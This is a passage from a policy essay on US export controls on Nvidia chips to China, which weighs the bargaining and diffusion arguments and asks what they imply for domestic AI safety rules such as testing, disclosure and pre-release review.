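The evidence fits the bargaining explanation less well. According to Caputo and Curi, when Lutnick warned that action would start a trade war, the other officials answered that China was already doing what he feared. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry then threatened countermeasures. Officials who put the truce first would be unlikely to publish the rule three days before Trump met Xi, unless they meant to trade it away at the meeting. Bessent's remarks after the trip, as reported by PBS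 News, give no sign that they did.

Conservative critics had wanted tighter rules for months. West (2026), in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, compares the chip sales to General Electric and Boeing supplying parts of the Apollo 11 rocket to the Soviet Union. West lobbies for Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's political arm. His comparison works if AI has a finish line, as the race to the moon did. A defender of the sales would compare the chips to airliners, which Boeing has sold to China for decades while China struggled to build its own. West also avoided blaming Trump. Five months after Trump approved selling China the H200, West described one bill as writing the president's "prohibition" on the sale into law.

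One of the bills West supports, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to build location tracking or similar safeguards into advanced chips. This would make smuggling harder, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to trust the chips, because it would confirm Chinese state media's earlier warnings that foreign chips might be traceable.

### Would a burden make American companies more inventive too?

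Huang has argued that depriving China of American chips only helps companies like Huawei catch up. If shortages make companies inventive, a safety rule might also be good for American companies. People who use this argument against chip controls should then worry less about regulation, but they rarely do.

The claim could mean that hardship leads people to find better methods. DeepSeek became famous for training good models cheaply, but Smith and Burack report that it delayed a model after technical trouble training it on Chinese chips. In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued similarly that well-designed environmental rules could push companies to innovate in ways that more than covered the cost of the rules. Economists have since found that such rules often do prompt innovation but less often pay for themselves. Hardship probably made DeepSeek more efficient without making up for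 the chips it lacked. If so, chip controls still slow China, and safety rules still cost American companies something.

The stronger version of Huang's claim is that stopping Nvidia from selling in China protects Huawei from competition and gives it customers it could not otherwise have won. Earlier American export rules helped the German software company Brokat and European satellite makers in the same way.

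Most domestic safety rules do not favor foreign competitors in this way. Colorado's law applies whether a business's model came from California or Hangzhou, so a Chinese model would have no advantage there. A rule that delays only American releases could favor Chinese developers, because foreign customers could choose a Chinese model in the meantime. The argument that safety rules favor foreign competitors therefore counts against a long review before release, but has little force against laws on disclosure or discrimination.

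Critics of the sales who argue that a lack of compute slows Chinese developers must also accept that spending compute and staff time on safety tests slows American ones, though the effect is much smaller than the help China would get from a million H200s.

### The version that survives

Sacks and Huang were right that export bans sent customers to Huawei. Their remedy of selling older chips has not worked because Beijing keeps most of them out, and it cannot work until Beijing lets them in. The best remaining case for the December 2025 approval is that the United States gave up little and helped avoid a dispute over rare earths, without offering Nvidia's newest chips or chipmaking tools. A weakness of this case is that the United States gave up little mainly because Beijing declined most of the offer.

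The diffusion argument partly supports dropping safety rules, mainly those that delay releases or make American AI expensive to use. It can also support keeping some rules, because foreign customers may ask for proof that American models are secure. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 by asking for similar proof about the chip.

The bargaining case limits how highly its supporters can value the lead, though it does not show whether any particular rule is good. Suppose an official accepted the loss of 3.8 months of lead, the estimate for a million H200s, in return for the benefits of the truce. To that official, a month of lead is worth at most about a quarter of those benefits. To reject a 30-day review of new models, which would shorten the lead by a month at most, the official must think the review would prevent less than about a quarter as much harm as the truce did good. For testing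 and disclosure laws, which would shorten the lead by about five days, the figure is about 4%. The official might well believe both, but would then have to defend a judgement about how dangerous AI is, which China's progress would not settle.
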